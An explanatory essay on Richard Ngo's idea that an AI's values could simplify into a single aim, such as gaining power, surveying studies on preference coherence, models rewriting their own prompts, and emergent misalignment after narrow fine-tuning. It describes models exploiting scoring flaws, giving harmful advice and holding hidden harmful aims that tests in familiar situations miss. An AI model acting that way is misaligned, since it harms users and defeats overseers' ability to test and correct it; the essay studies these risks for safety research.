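Richard Ngo wrote about human reflection mainly to explain a worry about AI. In *Value systematization*, he suggests that an AI could start with values its users accept and later treat them as special cases of a simpler value that its users would reject. He thinks this is the most plausible way for a highly capable AI to end up with aims that give it a reason to seize power. People's values do not reliably become fewer when they reflect, but this can reassure us about AI only where the causes are similar, because training does not change an AI in the way that experience changes a person.

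### How training could simplify an AI's values

Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each making the network slightly better at producing the answers its developers want. Nobody writes values into the weights directly, but Ngo thinks we can still describe a trained model as balancing values such as obedience, brevity and kindness when it responds.

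Ngo expects an advanced AI to learn a mixture of values at first. People would approve of some, such as honesty, and of others, such as curiosity, only in some contexts. The AI might also learn values that people dislike but sometimes reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy when it is not. He expects such an AI to behave acceptably, because extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of its values at once. An AI that had reduced its values to one would no longer have this protection.

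In one of his benign examples, an AI that values human morality and coordinating with other AIs comes to value benevolence towards other agents. In a harmful one, an AI that values curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources comes to value gaining power over the world. Both changes resemble the teenager's realisation that litter, whaling and felling old woods all bother her for the same reason. So if we found that an AI's values were becoming simpler, we still would not know whether they were becoming better.

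Training seems to favour simple solutions. If developers keep training a network after it has stopped improving on its examples, it sometimes becomes much better at new cases, an effect called grokking. The standard explanation is that the network has found a simple general rule, much as the invented learner with 35 bits of exceptions could switch to a 6-bit rule. Developers often strengthen this tendency with weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero during training.

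A model's own reasoning could have a similar effect. Suppose a model resolves an unfamiliar conflict between honesty and kindness by working out what is best for the user. If training rewards that answer, the weights change so that the model reaches it more directly next time. Ngo calls this distilling the model's thoughts into its weights. He adds that if developers reward models for accurately describing their intentions before a task, models may come to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify. A model might also identify which new values would best unify its old ones, in order to have training build them in.

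Ngo also describes forces of conservatism, which would preserve the AI's existing values. Each training step changes the weights only slightly. The early layers of a network can be harder to change than later ones, so any core values stored there may survive. Developers may also deliberately slow changes in a model's values, because a model whose values often shifted would be unreliable. But a small change in the weights could still matter a great deal. For example, a model that was honest for its own sake might become honest only because honesty earns trust, and its answers could stay the same for a long time.

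Training can also make values narrower. Ngo imagines an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources and is then trained only on tasks where the sole resource is money. Valuing money alone would earn as much reward, and if it were also simpler, the broader value might disappear. The same process could remove a hidden harmful aim that rarely affected what the AI did.

On balance, Ngo expects AIs to systematize less than people do. Human brains have far less capacity and far less data to learn from than artificial networks, so people need simple ideas more. He therefore expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than humans, and doubts they would adopt an absurdly simple aim, such as filling the universe with one kind of molecule, because it would conflict with their earlier values. But grokking is a reason for caution about this argument, since networks with enough capacity to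 memorise their examples sometimes go on to find the general rule anyway.

### Which human causes of change could carry over

Of the causes found in humans, conflict between values is the most likely to apply to AI. An AI assistant constantly has to answer people like Jonas, who ask for an honest opinion and hope for praise. But conflict does not always make people's values simpler. Most people who read about killing a healthy patient for his organs still judged it wrong, and weakened their principle about saving lives. An AI could likewise learn an exception instead of simplifying its values, depending partly on the cases in its training and the answers its developers rewarded.

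The habit of giving reasons might carry over to models too, since many write out their reasoning before answering. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether written reasoning brings a model's advice closer to its stated values. After reading about someone who wanted advice, each model stated which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage or discourage. It then gave advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice expressed, and the researchers scored how closely they matched the stated values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

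Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.45 to 0.42, and only Gemini-3-Flash improved, from 0.48 to 0.50. Random labels would have scored about 0.30. GPT-4o often mentioned power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. A model's written reasons can therefore become tidy without controlling what it does. Similarly, ethicists in the American survey often condemned eating meat but ate it about as often as other professors.

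Limited memory probably does not affect AI values in the same way as human values. People may forget that they wanted a stronger economy only for the sake of Alice and Bob, and Reyna found that exact details fade from memory before their gist does. A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so the exceptions it has learned don't fade between conversations. If human values broaden mainly through forgetting, we have little reason to expect the same of a model in use. Further training could still overwrite old values, depending on what developers train the model to do.

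Social roles affect people and models differently. Adults can often choose surroundings that suit their values, but a model cannot choose its users, and a few lines of instructions can give it a new role in every conversation. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows that what a model learns in one role can stay there. In one experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in a task's scoring while playing a character called Playful Mentor. If the researchers had already trained the models to respond in this role much as they did by default, the behaviour spread further beyond the role, and a score for how far it stayed within the role fell from 18.5 points to about zero. How much a model's behaviour varies across contexts may therefore depend on how closely the roles it is trained in resemble its default character, and need not fall with experience.

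That default character is also the nearest thing a model has to an adult identity, although developers largely shape it in advance. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. The models clustered in a small region at or beyond the edge of the human range. Yet a small change of wording could reverse a model's answer to a single question. People who care about being moral are more consistent than this from one question to the next, or at least try to be. The clustering also shows only that models resemble one another, not that their values are simple, since two models could hold the same ten basic values.

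### Are larger models more coherent?

If training pushes values towards a single system, more capable models might have more orderly preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such order in 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They swapped the order of the options to make sure a model was not just picking whichever came first.

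Larger models gave more decisive answers and were less likely to contradict themselves by preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. A statistical model that gives each outcome a score, or utility, and usually picks the higher-scoring one could therefore reproduce most of their choices.

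Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit scores to a fixed list of choices, so they tested whether the preferences would extend sensibly to new cases. From outcomes in the earlier study, they built 100 ladders of seven outcomes each, in which one desirable or undesirable feature grew steadily stronger. To give an invented example, a ladder about religious freedom might start with people who may worship only at home and end with people who may worship wherever they like. The researchers compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each.

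A model that values religious freedom should choose a higher rung on the religious freedom ladder over a pet parrot at least as often as it chooses a lower rung over the parrot. On average, this pattern held all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they could usually tell which was better, but they did not apply that ranking consistently in other comparisons.

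This table shows the percentage of cases in which a model's preference never fell as the feature grew stronger:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was more coherent than the largest, so coherence did not rise steadily with size. Written reasoning made preferences more orderly in five of these six models, even if it does not always make a model's advice match its stated values. Models did worst on personal freedom and religion, which Ajayi and colleagues attribute to disagreement in the training text.

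A model fails the test for a single small dip anywhere on the ladder, but it would pass if it chose the ladder's outcome every time, whichever rung it saw. Claude Opus 4.6 responded less to the rungs than most models did, so its high scores may partly reflect insensitivity to the feature's strength. Comparing models by size is also difficult because developers often train small models to imitate large ones. The two studies are compatible if larger models rank a fixed list more consistently but do not apply the underlying values more reliably to variations on it.

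### Why coherent preferences need not be simple

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they cover every pair of outcomes and contain no cycles. A random ranking would meet both conditions. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so listing an answer for each would take 124,750 bits. A ranking determines all of those answers and takes only about 3,770 bits to specify. Coherent preferences are therefore much shorter to state than an arbitrary set of answers, but their order may still follow no general principle.

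A model that preferred whichever outcome left more people alive would also be coherent, and its rule would fit in a few words. Both models' preferences could be free of cycles. To tell the models apart, we would have to see how much of the ranking a few general values could predict, and whether those values also predicted choices about outcomes not on the list.

A simple rule can also produce incoherent preferences. Suppose an assistant prefers one reply to another if the first is better on at least two of honesty, kindness and brevity.

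| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

The assistant prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its rule is one sentence long. Removing the cycle would require stating how much each value matters, which would make the rule longer.

Counting the values a model expresses does not show how many are basic rather than derived from other values. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* uses a list of 3,302 values that Anthropic's model Claude expressed in use, including "dramatic craft" and "copyright respect". Someone who cared only about helping people could express both. Rankings of the values predicted how models behaved on some new questions, but not consistently, so a tidy ranking may be a poor guide to what a model will do.

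### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Preferences measured at one moment cannot show whether reflection simplifies them. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closer to testing this by letting six models revise their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before every conversation. Each model started with a blank prompt, drafted a version, tested it in conversations, and then adopted it, rejected it or stopped. The models were given either no goal, the task of creating a happier version of themselves, or the task of creating a better one. Each model completed three runs under each condition, for 54 runs in all.

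Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in every run, usually after a few versions, and dropped more value terms than they added. In the most extreme run, Sonnet's prompt shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro kept replacing old value terms with new ones, while the total stayed about the same. Other models added to their lists: Grok-4 kept adding virtues when asked to improve itself, and one of GPT-5.1's prompts about happiness grew to more than 2,800 words.

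Given the same opportunity to reflect, some models compressed their prompts, some reshuffled them and some expanded them. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, but they were already in the first version. Stroganov also asked five of the original models about their values directly. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers, though sometimes only slightly. In revising their prompts, the models seem mostly to have restated values they already had from training.

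These results describe the text of the prompts, which can change without changing behaviour. One GPT-4o run went through 101 versions, but in 20 comparisons of answers written under earlier and later GPT-4o prompts, the judge could not reliably prefer either. Conversely, Sonnet's prompt shrank to eight words, but the weights never changed during the experiment, so they could supply everything the prompt no longer mentioned, including all the detail about how to be helpful. A person can similarly hold a short moral theory while their feelings stay the same.

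### High scores on Kohlberg's stages

Models also sound as if they have reached the top of Kohlberg's scale. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and used other language models to assign each answer to a stage. Of more than 600 answers, 86% were at Stages 5 or 6 and 10% at Stage 4. The researchers put the typical human figures at roughly 20% and 50%. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and even the smallest model averaged 5.17.

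Kasat and colleagues think the models have learned to talk like people with mature moral judgement without developing that judgement, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They point out that people reason at different Kohlberg stages about different dilemmas, and that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. This last point is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons and not their choices.

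Another reading is that the scoring scheme and the training reward the same kind of language. Developers train models to give answers that people find ethical. Such answers often mention rights and dignity, and Kohlberg's scheme ranks that language near the top. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. If it is right, the scores are weak evidence of either good or bad reasoning by the models.

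The small differences in stage between dilemmas also do not show that the models ignored the details of each case. A model could defend the right to life in Heinz's case and a patient's right to the truth in another, and both answers would count as Stage 5. The researchers did not vary one feature of a dilemma at a time, so they could not measure how many considerations went into each judgement.

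### Broad changes from narrow training

A small amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the training. In the first well-known case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

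The spread of one bad habit into a broadly bad character looks like systematization in reverse order. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as contested. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character that the model had already learned to imitate, others that the model infers bad intentions from the examples, and others that the training process itself is responsible. Another possible explanation is that the broad rule is simpler, since "give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about medicine, and good advice about everything else".

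Some evidence fits the idea that narrow solutions are hard to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the schedule on which a model learned one narrow task. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well while keeping better behaviour elsewhere. We would expect this if training favoured the broad solution, but it doesn't show that simplicity is the reason.

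Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a more informative test. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed roughly the same line in most of the models:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

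Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If *α* were −0.5 and *β* were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on repairs about 31% of the time. Raising the medical rate to 84% would raise the repair rate to about 54%.

If the pull towards simplicity made bad behaviour spread, stronger weight decay should make it spread further for the same amount of learning. In the model the researchers examined most closely, changing the weight decay altered *β* by at most 0.13. Restricting training to simpler changes in the weights had just as little effect. This is some evidence against the explanation, although small weights are a crude sign of simple values. Ngo would prefer to measure simplicity in the circuits that produce a model's answers.

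The choice of layers to train mattered more. Unsafe behaviour spread further when the researchers changed only the first three layers than when they changed only the last three. For the step from medicine to home repairs, *β* was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. This fits Ngo's suggestion that early layers may hold a model's more basic values. But depth made hardly any difference to how far flattery spread, so the pattern may be limited to certain kinds of behaviour.

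A broad change in a model's behaviour also need not come from one new value. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad answers could differ greatly in the kinds of bad behaviour they showed. If fine-tuning had given them all one simple aim, such as causing harm, we would expect their behaviour to be more alike.

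Values may spread because a model stores them in overlapping ways. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) reports that training a model to express one of 15 values also brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found that some models mix up moral, grammatical and economic value. Children separate moral rules from conventions by about age 4, so a model that confuses a good deed with a grammatical sentence is missing a distinction that people make. Its values might look simple, but they would resemble those of a learner who has not yet noticed a distinction rather than those of an adult who has found what two cases have in common.

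The changes can also be shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from harmful fine-tuning after seeing only a few good examples. The quick recovery depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the lengths were equalised, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. A person who had reorganised their values around a new principle would presumably be harder to change.

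None of these experiments tests whether a model has come to treat its old values as cases of a new one. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models generalise from deep values or from shallow preferences, but a model that had learned ten separate deep values could do as well on it as one that had merged them into a single value.

### Which inferences hold and which fail

The safest inferences from people to AI are about measurement, because they do not depend on the kind of mind. A utilitarian can hold a short theory and still feel drawn to honesty, and a model can write an eight-word prompt and keep all its trained habits, so a short statement of values does not show that the underlying motivations are simple. For both people and AI, the simplicity of a value also depends on the concepts they already have. Ngo argues from this that a superintelligent AI might find human flourishing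 nearly as simple to value as power, because it would already have both concepts.

It is also reasonable to infer that conflicts between an AI's values will lead to some change. But it doesn't follow that the AI will end up with fewer values, because people often respond to such conflicts by making exceptions, and several of the models that revised their own prompts made them longer.

Utilitarians are poor evidence that AIs will compress their values, since people who adopt the theory tend to care unusually strongly about simplicity. The fact that most people keep many values is equally poor evidence that AIs will. People's old feelings may persist after they change theories because reflection only weakly affects those feelings. Training directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour, so it could in principle remove a motive that a person would have kept for life.

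Comparisons between a model's size and a person's age fail too. Researchers can follow one child into adulthood, but a large model does not develop from a small one. It learns from text by people at every stage of moral development at once, so it can talk about universal rights without ever having argued that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug because he might go to prison.

Ngo also offers an analogy that is harder to judge, comparing an AI to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. An AI might likewise systematize its values only when it meets a situation unlike any in its training. People sometimes discover what they care about in this way, as readers of the transplant story may have done. If AIs do the same, tests in familiar situations could find many well-balanced values in a system that would later act on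 only one.
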